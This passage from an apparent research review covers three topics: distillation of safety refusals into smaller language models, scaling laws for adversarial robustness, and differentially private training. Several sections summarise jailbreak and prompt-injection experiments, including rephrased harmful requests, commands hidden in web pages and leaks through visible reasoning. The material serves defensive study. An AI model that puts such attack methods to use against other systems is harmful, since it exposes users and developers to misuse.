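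Recent work still often uses moderately robust teachers. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Collaboratively Guided Adversarial Robust Distillation with Teacher-Favorable Examples*, use one with 54.33% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. For each picture, they search for a permitted alteration that leaves the teacher at least as confident in the correct class as it was on the original. They then train the student on the teacher's outputs for both the altered picture and an attacked one. Their ResNet-18 student reached 52.46% robust accuracy, 0.44 points above the best older method, but lost 1.32 points of clean accuracy. Adding confident supervision did not reduce robustness here, but they did not test it with the highly confident teachers that had caused trouble.

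Distillation has also helped in certified training. Melis and colleagues combine an adversarially trained teacher with the usual calculated limits on the student's outputs. The teacher and student have the same design, and only the limits contribute to the robustness proof. Their method achieved the best certified accuracy on several benchmarks. Copying the teacher's outputs outperformed copying its internal features by up to 5.40 points.

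## Distillation: copying refusals into smaller language models

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. If the developer can see the teacher's probabilities, a student can learn to match them, as the image classifiers did. Some commercial teachers return only text, so the student has to train on that instead.

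*Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that student models trained to copy a teacher's refusals did not become safer. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues, 2026) reports that students that already refused harmful requests began to answer more of them after copying only harmless skills from a teacher.

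### Refusals copied from o1-mini

Most safety training is in English, and models refuse less reliably in languages with little training text, such as Swahili. Zhang and colleagues hoped that distillation would fix this with little compute. They sent OpenAI's o1-mini 28,190 harmful or sensitive prompts in ten languages from the XSafety dataset, then fine-tuned three open models on its replies. They used LoRA, which freezes a model's weights and trains small added matrices, here about 0.5% of the total parameters.

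For the test they used MultiJail, a separate set of 315 harmful prompts in ten languages, six of which were missing from the training data. GPT-4o judged each reply as safe, unsafe or invalid, meaning incoherent or irrelevant. The attack success rate is the share judged unsafe, and o1-mini itself scored 3.1%. The table also gives accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems:

| Student | Attack success, before | Attack success, after | Mathematics, before | Mathematics, after |
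|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 70.4% | 62.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 60.6% | 53.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 92.1% | 87.5% |

Repeat runs confirmed two of the three rises in attack success rate. Gemma-2-2B averaged 19.7% over five runs and Qwen3-8B averaged 8.6%, both significantly above their starting rates. The four Llama-3-8B runs ranged from 11.7% to 13.9%, so its change was not significant. In the three runs where its rate fell slightly, its share of safe replies also fell, from 77.3% to about 71%, because more replies were invalid.

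Larger students also got worse. Attack success rose from 3.2% to 11.6% for Llama-2-13B, from 4.8% to 11.6% for Gemma-3-12B and from 6.9% to 7.7% for Qwen3-14B. The rises were large for both Gemma models and small for both Qwen models, so the model family seems to matter more than size. Most of these students started within four points of the teacher, which left little room for improvement. Llama-3-8B had the most room but did not improve.

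Some of the increase in unsafe replies came not from lost refusals but from the student becoming fluent enough to give harmful answers in a language where it had previously written nonsense. Before distillation, 87% of Qwen3-8B's replies in Swahili were invalid. Afterwards, that share was about ten points lower and the share of unsafe replies was correspondingly higher.

The automated judge, GPT-4o, adds some uncertainty. In a sample of 300 replies, it called 150 unsafe, while people called 136 unsafe. That difference is too small to explain Gemma-2-2B's rise, but it is larger than the changes in Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B. The same judge scored every model before and after training, so some of its error may cancel out.

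### Three proposed causes

Zhang and colleagues' first explanation concerns the training data. Many of o1-mini's replies were not plain refusals. One, for instance, discussed a notorious historical figure at length without endorsing anything harmful. Zhang and colleagues call such replies boundary data because they are safe but close to harmful material. Earlier research had linked such data to weaker safety. Gemma-3-12B, used as a judge, classified 33.1% of the replies as boundary data, 57.2% as simple refusals and 9.7% as neither.

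When a student model is trained on such replies, its data pairs many dangerous-sounding prompts with long, engaged answers. It may copy the careful manner without learning when to refuse. In one published example, o1-mini flatly refused to help with a violent crime, while a fine-tuned student offered safety precautions and a legal warning.

The second proposed cause is that students may copy and amplify whatever makes the teacher fail on a few prompts. The third is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on narrow new material overwrites what a network learned earlier, including from its original safety training.

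Zhang and colleagues directly tested only the explanation based on boundary data, by repeating the fine-tuning with simple refusals alone. Attack success fell to 5.9% for Llama-3-8B and 4.0% for Qwen3-8B, below their original rates. For Gemma-2-2B it fell from 21.6% to 12.0%, still more than twice the original rate. The mathematics scores hardly recovered, at 61.5% for Llama, 87.7% for Qwen and 55.3% for Gemma. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) describes a similar trade-off in an earlier method, where short standard refusals restored a model's safety but could substantially weaken its reasoning.

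Zhang and colleagues consider forgetting the most important cause, and the mathematics scores show that the students lost earlier abilities. However, two students lost about as much mathematical ability with the filtered data and still became safer, which suggests that their main problem was the content of the replies. Forgetting may explain more of the change in Gemma-2-2B.

The filter removed more than boundary data. It discarded the replies classed as neither, including any in which o1-mini complied with a harmful request, so part of the benefit may have come from removing the teacher's failures. It also shrank the training set by 43%. Removing the same number of replies at random would show how much of the benefit came from training on less data.

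Better evidence for inherited weakness comes from AI agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) reports that students can acquire a teacher's unsafe habits even from filtered data. Unsafe behaviour rose by 34.3 points in one setting and was 20 points above a control in another, though results varied widely between training runs. The student scored about as well as the baseline on three ability tests, so those tests would have missed the problem. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) notes that evaluations of distilled models usually check only such abilities. But the agents' teachers were already unsafe, whereas o1-mini was safer than any of the three main students, so inherited weakness explains Zhang and colleagues' results less convincingly.

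### Distilling harmless skills

Budathoki and colleagues distilled larger models into smaller ones from the same families: Llama-3.1-8B into Llama-3.2-3B, Gemma-2-9B into Gemma-2-2B, and Qwen2.5-7B into Qwen2.5-3B. They trained on Dolly, a collection of ordinary instructions and answers, and used no harmful prompts. Half of the loss trained the smaller model to reproduce Dolly's answers, and the other half trained it to match the larger model's probabilities.

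They varied the prompt template, the format that surrounds each instruction. A chat template marks the user's and the assistant's turns with special control tokens, while their plain template uses only ordinary text. Every model in the main comparison used its chat template during testing, as it would in normal use. These are the attack success rates on two sets of harmful requests, SORRY-Bench and HarmBench:

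| Student | Before distillation | After, plain template | After, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 26.7% / 12.2% | 27.4% / 29.8% | 30.9% / 39.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 16.0% / 11.6% | 19.2% / 14.3% | 51.4% / 19.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36.3% / 17.7% | 34.9% / 17.8% | 41.0% / 30.8% |

The chat template made every student less safe but more useful than the plain template did. Llama-3.2-3B's score for similarity to reference answers rose from 19.8 to 24.8 with the plain template and to 29.0 with the chat template. A developer who measured only usefulness would therefore choose the less safe template.

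The large HarmBench rise for Llama-3.2-3B under the plain template is less dependable, because with a different distillation loss that student scored 12.6%, almost the same as before training. The chat-template student still scored 26.6%, so the difference between templates remained.

Much of the damage can occur without a teacher. When Budathoki and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B on Dolly's answers alone, using the chat template, its SORRY-Bench rate rose to 53.2%, slightly more than with distillation. The same training raised the larger Gemma-2-9B's rate from 12.1% to 46.4%. For Llama-3.2-3B, though, distillation did more damage than plain fine-tuning, with HarmBench rates of 39.8% and 22.5% respectively.

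Budathoki and colleagues suspect that a model's refusals depend partly on the control tokens. If so, training on thousands of harmless examples in the chat format, all answered, could weaken the link between that format and refusal. Measurements of the refusal direction, which is the average difference between a model's internal activity on harmful and harmless prompts, fit this idea. On a scale where 1 means the direction is unchanged, it scored 0.97 to 0.99 after plain-template distillation but 0.53 to 0.75 after chat-template distillation. In a small test with 40 harmful prompts, adding the original direction back to the plain-template students reduced attack success rates, in two cases to zero.

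The researchers conclude that the student's template matters most, but their own experiment suggests otherwise. When they gave teacher and student different templates, hardly any safety was lost:

| Student's template | Teacher's template | Llama-3.2-3B, HarmBench | Gemma-2-2B, SORRY-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Plain | 29.8% | 19.2% |
| Plain | Chat | 11.4% | 16.9% |
| Chat | Plain | 13.4% | 18.3% |
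| Chat | Chat | 39.8% | 51.4% |

Using a chat template only for the student raised attack success by just one or two points, so the large increase came from using it for both student and teacher. The student-only effect may have been small because a student learns less of anything from a teacher that uses a different format. Usefulness scores for the mismatched students would help settle this.

Budathoki and colleagues suggest distilling with the plain template and deploying with the chat template. This works only while the model is used with the chat template. When they tested Gemma-2-2B in the plain format, its SORRY-Bench rate was 19.9% before distillation, 41.0% after plain-template distillation and 71.5% after chat-template distillation. Anyone who downloads an open model can choose the plain format, so the method does not fully preserve the original refusals.

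The two studies, by teams of six and four researchers, both rely on automated judges and mostly on LoRA. Zhang and colleagues also tried full fine-tuning on Gemma-2-2B, which gave 19.8%, close to the LoRA result. A more important limit is that each team trained on only one kind of data, either replies to harmful or sensitive prompts or answers to harmless instructions. A developer could mix the two, but neither study shows how much damage would remain.

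### Distillation that did transfer refusal

Some experiments in 2026 succeeded, including one that used nearly the same materials as Zhang and colleagues. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, by Qin, Wang and colleagues, also took its training prompts from XSafety, tested on MultiJail and included Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B. The teacher was a frozen copy of the student. The student received a harmful prompt in, say, Bengali, while the teacher also received the English version and an instruction to reason in English, the language in which its safety training is strongest. The student then learned to match the teacher's probabilities.

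The failure rate fell from 21.2% to 2.0% for Llama-3-8B and from 21.7% to 10.0% for Qwen3-8B, with little or no loss of general ability. Qin and colleagues count invalid replies as failures, so their rates aren't comparable with Zhang and colleagues' rates. The method requires a model that already refuses reliably in one language.

They also tried ordinary fine-tuning on written safe answers, which is close to what Zhang and colleagues did. The failure rate fell to 8.5% for Llama-3-8B and 17.1% for Qwen3-8B. Copying text can therefore transfer refusal, which again suggests that the content of o1-mini's replies was part of the problem. But the fine-tuning also cut Llama-3-8B's score on a multilingual knowledge test from 48.2% to 17.7%.

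A model can also learn from a copy of itself that refuses everything. In *SafeSteer*, Li, An and colleagues (2026) made this teacher by adding the refusal direction to the model's internal activity. They trained the student on just 100 harmful prompts and corrected only the probabilities of 50 tokens typical of refusals. Average attack success fell from 4.59% to 1.48% for Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 3.75% to 3.54% for Llama-3-8B.

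Results with a separate teacher are less consistent. *ThinkSafe* (2026) reports that safety data from another model family sometimes made a student safer but lowered its reasoning scores in every pairing tested. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) finds that a student's safety does not rise in proportion to its teacher's size or capability, much as the most robust image teachers did not produce the most robust students. The general ability of a 14-billion-parameter student fell by about half after it learned from the reasoning of a weak 1.5-billion-parameter teacher.

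Shang and colleagues had more success with a small teacher, SafeLM-1.7B, whose pretraining had included safety material. Their main student was an ordinary model of the same size. They compared training on the teacher's answers with training on the student's own answers, where the teacher supplies the probabilities it would have given at each token. They then fine-tuned every student on harmless mathematics problems to see whether its refusals lasted:

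| Safety training | Attack success, before mathematics | Attack success, after mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety post-training | 2.58% | 14.16% |
| SafeLM, on the teacher's answers | 0.31% | 15.47% |
| SafeLM, on the student's own answers | 0.16% | 5.16% |
| Post-trained teacher, on the student's own answers | 1.78% | 15.82% |

All the distilled students also trained on ordinary instruction and safety data, so the low starting rates weren't due to distillation alone. The difference appeared only after further training. The teacher's answers rarely include the openings that lead the student into harmful text, so a student trained on them gets little correction there. When the student writes the answers instead, the teacher can correct it where it goes wrong.

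Qin and colleagues found that it made little difference whether the teacher or the student wrote the answers for Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B. Their teacher was a copy of the student, so the two probably wrote similar text. They also measured safety without the later mathematics training that made Shang and colleagues' students differ from each other.

Distillation from SafeLM helped less when the students were larger models from another family. After the mathematics training, the distilled Llama-3-8B had an attack success rate of 11.86%, compared with 16.66% for the version given ordinary safety post-training. In a separate test on the 1.7-billion-parameter student, distillation kept its advantage when up to 10% of the later fine-tuning data was harmful, but lost it at 20%.

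## Scaling: how far more compute takes adversarial training

Distillation is a way to get good behaviour from a small model. A developer with more money can scale up instead, and can often predict what the extra money will buy. The tool for this is a scaling law, a formula that researchers fit to many training runs and then use to forecast larger ones. A common form is:

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

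N is the number of weights in the model and D is the number of training examples. The first term is the loss from the model being too small, and the second is the loss from having too little data. Both shrink as N and D grow. E is the loss that remains however large N and D become.

The exponents α and β determine how quickly the returns diminish. If α is 0.24, halving the first term takes about 18 times as many weights.

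### A scaling law for robust image classifiers

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, fitted such a law to adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation size of 8/255. They carried out 238 training runs. The networks behind the law had between 6 million and 316 million weights and trained on 5 million to 100 million generated pictures. The loss they measured combines performance on unaltered and attacked pictures. For generated pictures as good as real ones, the fitted law is:

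loss = 6.69/N^0.24 + 9.89/D^0.23 + 0.48

With 316 million weights and 100 million pictures, the three terms are about 0.06, 0.14 and 0.48. No amount of scaling can remove the last term, which is 70% of the total. Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted a straight line that converts loss into robust accuracy. On that line, a loss of 0.48 corresponds to about 90%, so the law predicts that robust accuracy will level off there.

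Real generators fall short of perfect pictures. The usual measure of the shortfall is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares generated pictures with real ones as a group and is zero when the two match. The seven sets of pictures in the study had FIDs from 1.65 to 35.54. Quality enters the law by changing two of its constants:

E′ = E × (1 + FID)^0.16

B′ = B × (1 + FID)^−0.28

Worse pictures raise E′, the permanent loss, and lower B′, the part of the loss that more data can remove. At an FID of 1.65, E′ is 0.56, which lowers the ceiling from about 90% to 84%. At an FID of 14.26, the ceiling is about 70%.

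The best way to divide compute between network size and number of pictures therefore depends on the quality of the pictures. If the network learns little from extra pictures, the developer should put more of the compute into a larger network. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated the best split by finding the run with the lowest loss at each level of compute. With the worst pictures, ten times as much compute calls for a network 5.4 times as large and 1.9 times as many pictures. With pictures at an FID of 1.76, the multiples are 3.6 and 2.7.

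Following this advice saved compute. The previous record-holder had 267 million weights and a robust accuracy of 70.69%, but according to the law it was too large for its training budget. A network of 79 million weights, trained on more pictures with the same budget, reached 71.59%.

Bartoldson and colleagues' best model had 366 million weights and trained on 500 million images, some of them repeats. Its robust accuracy was 73.71% and its clean accuracy 93.68%, when the best ordinary classifiers had a clean accuracy close to 100%. Training took more than 10^21 arithmetic operations. They estimate that training a model to human-level robustness would take about 10^30 operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips then available.

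### Pictures that no longer fit their labels

People don't score 100% on attacked pictures either. Three of the researchers tried to classify the 2,629 attacked test pictures that the best model had got wrong, and on average they recognised about 64% of them. They did much better on the unaltered versions. Assuming they would have classified the other 7,371 attacked pictures correctly, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%.

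That is almost exactly the law's ceiling, but the match may be partly coincidence. The people saw pictures altered to fool one particular network, whereas the ceiling is extrapolated from the law far beyond the largest training run.

The researchers judged 727 of the 2,629 pictures invalid because the label no longer described what a person could see. In 39% of these, most people made the same wrong choice as the model, often because the attack had produced a recognisable object of another class. Invalid pictures account for 28% of the model's errors. Without them, the model's robust accuracy rises to 79.49% and people's estimated accuracy to 96.46%, which still leaves a gap of 17 points.

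### Has the forecast held?

As of April 2026, the 73.71% model was still first on RobustBench, the public leaderboard for robust classifiers, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranked it first in June. *VanillaBench* reports a score of 75.28% for the most robust CIFAR-10 model, which is this network with an add-on, but a stronger attack has since reduced that score to 73.10%.

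Progress had already slowed. On the leaderboard, the 2018 network of Mądry and colleagues scores 44.04%, and the best model of October 2020 scores 65.87%. Gaining the next eight percentage points took almost four years.

The forecast that scaling would bring only slow gains has held, although nobody has tested it thoroughly. No later entry on the leaderboard used more generated images than the record-holder, so progress may have stalled only because researchers stopped paying for larger runs. Results are still far below the 90% ceiling.

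Scaling has brought larger gains on ImageNet. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier project that enlarged both the network and the dataset for adversarial training. The project used a network with about a billion weights and 5 billion training examples, and it raised robust accuracy by more than ten points, to 71% at a perturbation size of 4/255.

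Scale helps less without adversarial training. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 vision models trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. Ten times as much data lowered the attack success rate by 3.2% on average, and a model ten times larger lowered it by 13.4%. Their tests used masks, random noise and style changes, which are milder than attacks computed against the model itself. They conclude that data quality, network design and training objective matter more than scale.

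### Larger language models under attack

An attacker can make a language model misbehave by adding text to its input. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) studies how resistance to such attacks changes with scale. Most of its experiments turn language models into classifiers, for example to detect spam, because it is then clear whether an attack has worked. The models come from the Pythia family, from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion weights, and the newer Qwen2.5 family, from 0.5 billion to 14 billion. The attack success rate here is the share of correctly classified inputs that the model gets wrong after the attacker adds text.

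Without adversarial training, larger models were not reliably harder to fool. On film reviews, the main attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on spam, a model with 6.7 billion weights was easier to fool than one with 124 million. On a task that compares the lengths of two words, size made no difference.

Howe and colleagues then trained the classifiers in rounds. In each round they attacked 200 examples, added them to a growing pool and trained on a mixture of attacked and ordinary text. On several tasks, five rounds reduced attack success from over 90% to under 20%. Larger models reached a given level of robustness in fewer rounds but needed more compute overall, because each round used more.

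Howe and colleagues measured how much compute an attacker needs for a 2% success rate as the defender uses more compute for adversarial training. At every model size, doubling the defender's compute less than doubled the compute the attacker needed, so attackers gain more than defenders from extra compute if the model stays the same size. But the attackers' advantage shrank as models grew, and the researchers suggest that defenders could eventually gain the advantage if the trend continues.

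Robustness also depended on where the attack placed the hostile text. When the text moved from the end of the input to a point 90% of the way through, large models kept most of their robustness and small models kept less. When it moved to the beginning, no model resisted the attack reliably.

*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) reanalysed the data from this experiment, using a method fixed in advance, to estimate how much adversarial training it takes to bring attack success down to 10%. For Pythia models on the spam task, the compute needed grew as N^0.60, so a model ten times larger needed about four times as much. This agrees with Howe and colleagues' finding that larger models take more compute to defend. However, every Pythia model was pretrained on the same amount of text, so pretraining compute grows faster, in proportion to N. The compute needed for adversarial training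 therefore fell from about 0.3% of pretraining compute for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest.

The exponent may be too low. The smaller models trained for more rounds against attacks that strengthened more slowly, which probably inflated their compute use. The result also depends on the training attack. After training on random added text, no model reached the 10% target against the stronger attack with any amount of compute measured.

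Canale also measured the compute needed to correct other faults in Qwen2.5 models with up to 72 billion weights. The compute hardly changed with model size N for false answers, and it grew as N^0.48 for stated preferences such as seeking power. In both cases it grew more steeply among the larger models, so a law fitted mostly to small models could underestimate the compute that larger ones need.

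The attacks discussed so far use a lot of compute, but attacks that use little often work too. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi et al., 2026) attacked three Qwen2.5 chat models and measured the compute needed to succeed on half of a set of harmful requests. An attack that uses the model's gradients needed 20 times more compute against the model with 7 billion weights than against the one with 0.5 billion, mostly because a target 14 times larger takes more compute to run. An attack that wraps the request in ready-made wording needed only 2.8 times more, and within ten attempts it still succeeded 94% of the time against the largest model. A developer who tested only the gradient attack would overestimate the protection that size provides.

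### More time to think

A developer can also scale the compute a finished model uses to answer, either by drawing many answers and filtering them or by letting the model write out a longer chain of reasoning before it replies. Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI tested longer reasoning on o1-preview and o1-mini, without any adversarial training for the attacks they tried.

In one test, the model solved arithmetic problems while the attacker inserted text into a passage it was told to ignore. In another, it read web pages containing hostile commands. In most settings, attack success fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. Longer reasoning also improves ordinary performance, so here a capability technique helped meet the safety constraint without reducing ability.

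Longer reasoning helped much less with harmful requests. An automated attacker that could rephrase a request succeeded within a few attempts, however long the model reasoned. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity, because a rephrased question often has a legitimate use and answering it may not break any rule. More reasoning helps a model apply a clear rule, but it doesn't help when no rule covers the request.

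Human attackers found the model harder to break when it reasoned for longer. Forty testers, who did not know which of five reasoning levels they faced, needed an average of 11.0 attempts per successful attack at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest. The improvement was uneven, with averages close to 16 at all three levels in between.

*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on 12 open models, with reasoning limits from 100 to 16,000 tokens. With longer reasoning, one model, QwQ-32B, correctly ignored about 75% of inserted commands, up from about 35%. For harmful requests, longer reasoning again made little difference.

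The result reversed when Wu and colleagues assumed that the attacker could read the reasoning. They counted a failure whenever hostile or secret material appeared anywhere in it, even if the final answer was safe. By this measure, the robustness of R1-Qwen-14B to inserted commands fell from about 90% to below 20%. If every token carries a chance p of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful token among L is:

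1 − (1 − p)^L

With p at one in 10,000, this is 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. How much the exposure matters depends on what the attacker wants. A password that appears in the reasoning has leaked, but an inserted command that the model mentions and then ignores may do no harm. Hiding the reasoning removes only part of the risk, because some models use software tools while they reason, and attackers can sometimes get a model to reveal its reasoning.

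Pictures were another weak point. On a set of attacked photographs, OpenAI's model still failed 39% of the time at the longest reasoning shown, down from 46%. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, whose team includes two of the researchers behind the CIFAR-10 scaling law, argue that reasoning can help only if the model perceives the attacked picture well enough to reason about it. They tested three related models on the same 200 photographs, with and without written reasoning:

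| Model | Adversarial training | Attacked pictures, without / with reasoning | Unaltered pictures, without / with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | None | 38.0% / 44.5% | 69.5% / 82.0% |
| FARE-LLaVA | Light | 56.0% / 65.5% | 61.5% / 71.0% |
| Delta2-LLaVA | Extensive | 62.0% / 73.0% | 62.0% / 72.5% |

On attacked pictures, reasoning raised accuracy by 6.5 points for the ordinary model and by 9.5 and 11 points for the other two. The test used only 200 pictures, so the differences between these gains are too small to be conclusive. Size did not make up for a lack of adversarial training, since reasoning raised the accuracy of an ordinary model with 90 billion weights by only half a point.

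A test with stronger attacks gives clearer support. McDonald and colleagues computed attacks directly against each model and repeated an instruction that contradicted the attacker's goal, to give the model more to process. With five repetitions, the average number of steps the attack needed rose from 25.4 to 63.2 for Delta2-LLaVA, but only from 6.2 to 7.4 for the ordinary model. The test covered just four pictures, with three questions about each, and allowed very large changes of up to 64/255 per pixel. When changes were limited to 16/255, light adversarial training was enough for the repetitions to help.

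For attacks on images, the benefit of extra computation at run time seems to depend on robustness the model acquired in training. McDonald and colleagues still don't recommend adversarial training for every model, because it can lower performance on unaltered inputs. They suggest reserving it for security applications.

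## Scaling: language models trained with a privacy guarantee

Adversarial training keeps improving slowly with more compute, but in training with a privacy guarantee, extra compute can almost stop helping. The best model for a given amount of compute is also far smaller than in ordinary training.

Language models sometimes reproduce passages of their training text word for word, including personal details. Differential privacy is the standard way to limit this risk. Let D and D′ be two datasets that are identical except for one person's data. A training procedure is differentially private if, for any set O of possible trained models:

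P(D leads to a model in O) ≤ e^ε × P(D′ leads to a model in O) + δ

The privacy budget is ε, and δ is a tiny allowance for rare outcomes that break the limit. For example, if training without Anna's record has a 1% chance of producing a model that guesses her address, adding her record can raise that chance to at most about 7.4% with a privacy budget of 2. Researchers often report results at a budget of 8, where e^ε is almost 3,000 and the formula sets no useful limit in this example.

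### Clipping and noise

The usual training algorithm works in rounds. In each round it draws a batch of B examples at random and computes a gradient for each, a list of numbers showing how the loss changes with every weight. It clips each gradient, which means shrinking any that is longer than 1 to a length of exactly 1. It then averages the clipped gradients and adds a separate random number for every weight:

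noisy gradient = (sum of clipped gradients)/B + noise

The algorithm uses this noisy gradient to update the weights. Clipping ensures that adding or removing one example moves the average by at most 1/B, and the noise is large enough to hide a change of that size. The total privacy loss from training depends on the amount of noise, the share of the dataset in each batch and the number of rounds.

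The noise seems to put large models at a disadvantage. If the noise on each of N weights has typical size s, its total length is about s√N. When s is 0.0001, this length is 1 for a model with 10^8 weights and 10 for a model with 10^10. The averaged gradient is never longer than 1, so in the larger model the noise is at least ten times as long as the gradient. De, Berrada and colleagues (2022), in *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale*, list several researchers who had concluded that large models are poorly suited to private training, and dispute that conclusion.

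The argument doesn't account for the direction of the noise. The noise spreads evenly over all N directions, so its typical size along any one of them is still 0.0001. If the useful gradients lie in only a few directions, most of the noise may do little harm. *When Does Differentially Private Learning Not Suffer in High Dimensions?* (2022) reports that a few directions do dominate the gradients when developers fine-tune large language models privately. It also proves, for a simpler class of problems, that the error need not grow with model size under certain conditions.

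McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, fitted one formula to their training runs that has the loss caused by noise growing only as N^0.07, where N is the model's size. By this formula, a model 100 times larger loses only about 1.4 times as much to noise, although the noise vector is ten times as long. They chose the formula's shape to match the curves, not from theory, and do not use it for their main results.

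A more important disadvantage of size is the compute it requires. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of weights multiplied by the batch size, the length of each text and the number of rounds. If compute, text length and the number of rounds stay fixed, a model with ten times as many weights must use batches one tenth the size. Each example then makes up a larger share of its batch, so hiding it can take almost ten times as much noise on every weight.

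### A scaling law with a privacy budget

McKenna and colleagues trained BERT models, which learn to fill in hidden words, at sizes from 4.5 million to 778 million weights. They used 18 noise levels and a baseline without noise. Every run in the main experiment used batches of 1,024 texts. They then calculated which combinations of batch size, dataset size and privacy budget would require each noise level, so they could use one set of runs to study many budgets.

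This shortcut assumes that privacy noise is much larger than the randomness from sampling a batch. *How Does Muon Work in Private Deep Learning?* (2026) supports the assumption, since the privacy noise in its language-model experiments was 26 to 192 times the upper limit on that randomness. But when McKenna and colleagues varied the batch size at a fixed noise level, smaller batches sometimes gave a lower loss, a result they could not explain.

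With 10^22 operations and data from 10^8 people, the best private model has about 10^8 weights, compared with about 10^10 under earlier scaling laws for ordinary training. The compute saved by using a smaller model goes to processing more text. The usual recommendation is 20 training tokens per weight, but for privacy budgets between 1 and 10 the best ratio is typically between 1,000 and 100,000.

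Weakening the guarantee does not quickly restore the ordinary settings. A privacy budget of 1,000 offers no meaningful formal protection against an attacker trying to learn whether someone's data was in the training set. Yet the best ratio at that budget behaved more like the ratio at a budget of 1 than the one in ordinary training.

Past a certain amount of compute, the loss almost stops falling. These are some of the estimated stopping points:

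| People in the dataset | Privacy budget | Compute (operations) | Loss | Best number of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^6 | 1 | 2.8 × 10^17 | 5.89 | 4.6 million |
| 10^6 | 4 | 8.8 × 10^18 | 4.62 | 19 million |
| 10^7 | 1 | 3.8 × 10^19 | 3.73 | 17 million |
| 10^7 | 4 | 3.8 × 10^20 | 2.81 | 49 million |
| 10^8 | 1 | 5.2 × 10^21 | 2.26 | 130 million |
| 10^8 | 4 | 4.4 × 10^22 | 1.66 | 330 million |

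The exact amount of compute at which the gains stop is uncertain. For 10^8 people and a privacy budget of 1, the paper's main text gives about 10^20 operations, far below the figure in the table. It is clearer that, at the same budget, having ten times as many people lets the model use more than 100 times as much compute before the gains stop.

Extra compute stops helping because developers mostly use it to reduce noise by training on larger batches. As batches grow, each person's data appears in more of them, which uses up the privacy budget faster and requires more noise. A larger dataset or privacy budget eases this problem. McKenna and colleagues estimate that training a private model with a billion weights optimally would take 10^23 operations, data from a billion people and a privacy budget of about 10.

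With 10^19 operations and data from 10^7 people, settings close to those for ordinary training give a model with 335 million weights and a batch size of 1,295. This model was predicted to perform very poorly at most privacy budgets. The best settings for private training needed a fifth of the compute to match the strongest of three fixed configurations, and less than a hundredth to match the ordinary settings.

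These results cover one family of models, one dataset and training from random weights. Every model in the study had fewer than a billion weights, so a larger model tested the law beyond the sizes studied.

### VaultGemma

Google carried out that test with VaultGemma, a language model with a billion weights. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the largest open-weight model trained with a privacy guarantee from the start. The team chose the settings with a revised scaling law, and the final loss was within 1% of the prediction.

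Training took 100,000 rounds, with about 518,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens in each batch. That is about 53 trillion tokens, or about 53,000 per weight. The team kept the sequences short so that it could use larger batches. The privacy budget was 2, and δ was about 10^−10.

The published settings imply noise of about 0.0000012 on each weight, or a total length of about 0.04 across a billion weights. With batches of only 1,024 sequences and the same noise before averaging, that length would have been about 19. Very large batches therefore made a model of this size workable, but also expensive to train.

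These are its scores beside those of Gemma 3 1B, a Google model of the same size trained without privacy, and GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019:

| Test | VaultGemma, 1 billion weights | Gemma 3, 1 billion | GPT-2, 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 68.0% | 77.4% | 70.5% |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 62.0% | 68.8% | 61.8% |
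| ARC-E (easier school science) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| ARC-C (harder school science) | 26.5% | 38.3% | 39.8% |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |

In Google's announcement of VaultGemma, Sinha and McKenna (2025) say it is about as useful as models trained without a privacy guarantee roughly five years earlier. That is fair for three of these six tests, but VaultGemma scores below GPT-2 on the other three, and it barely beats guessing on the harder science questions. The privacy guarantee doesn't account for the whole gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3, because VaultGemma follows the older Gemma 2 recipe.

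The guarantee covers one sequence of 1,024 tokens, not one person. When Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues gave VaultGemma the first 50 tokens of about a million training passages, it never continued with the next 50, even approximately. Diwan, Wang and Alabi ran a similar test in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, using passages that occur at least five times in a public collection of text. VaultGemma reproduced 7.6% of them exactly, compared with 10.7% for an ordinary Llama model of the same size. This is consistent with the guarantee, which treats every copy as a separate sequence. But a person whose details appear on many web pages gets much less protection than a privacy budget of 2 suggests.

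### Factual errors

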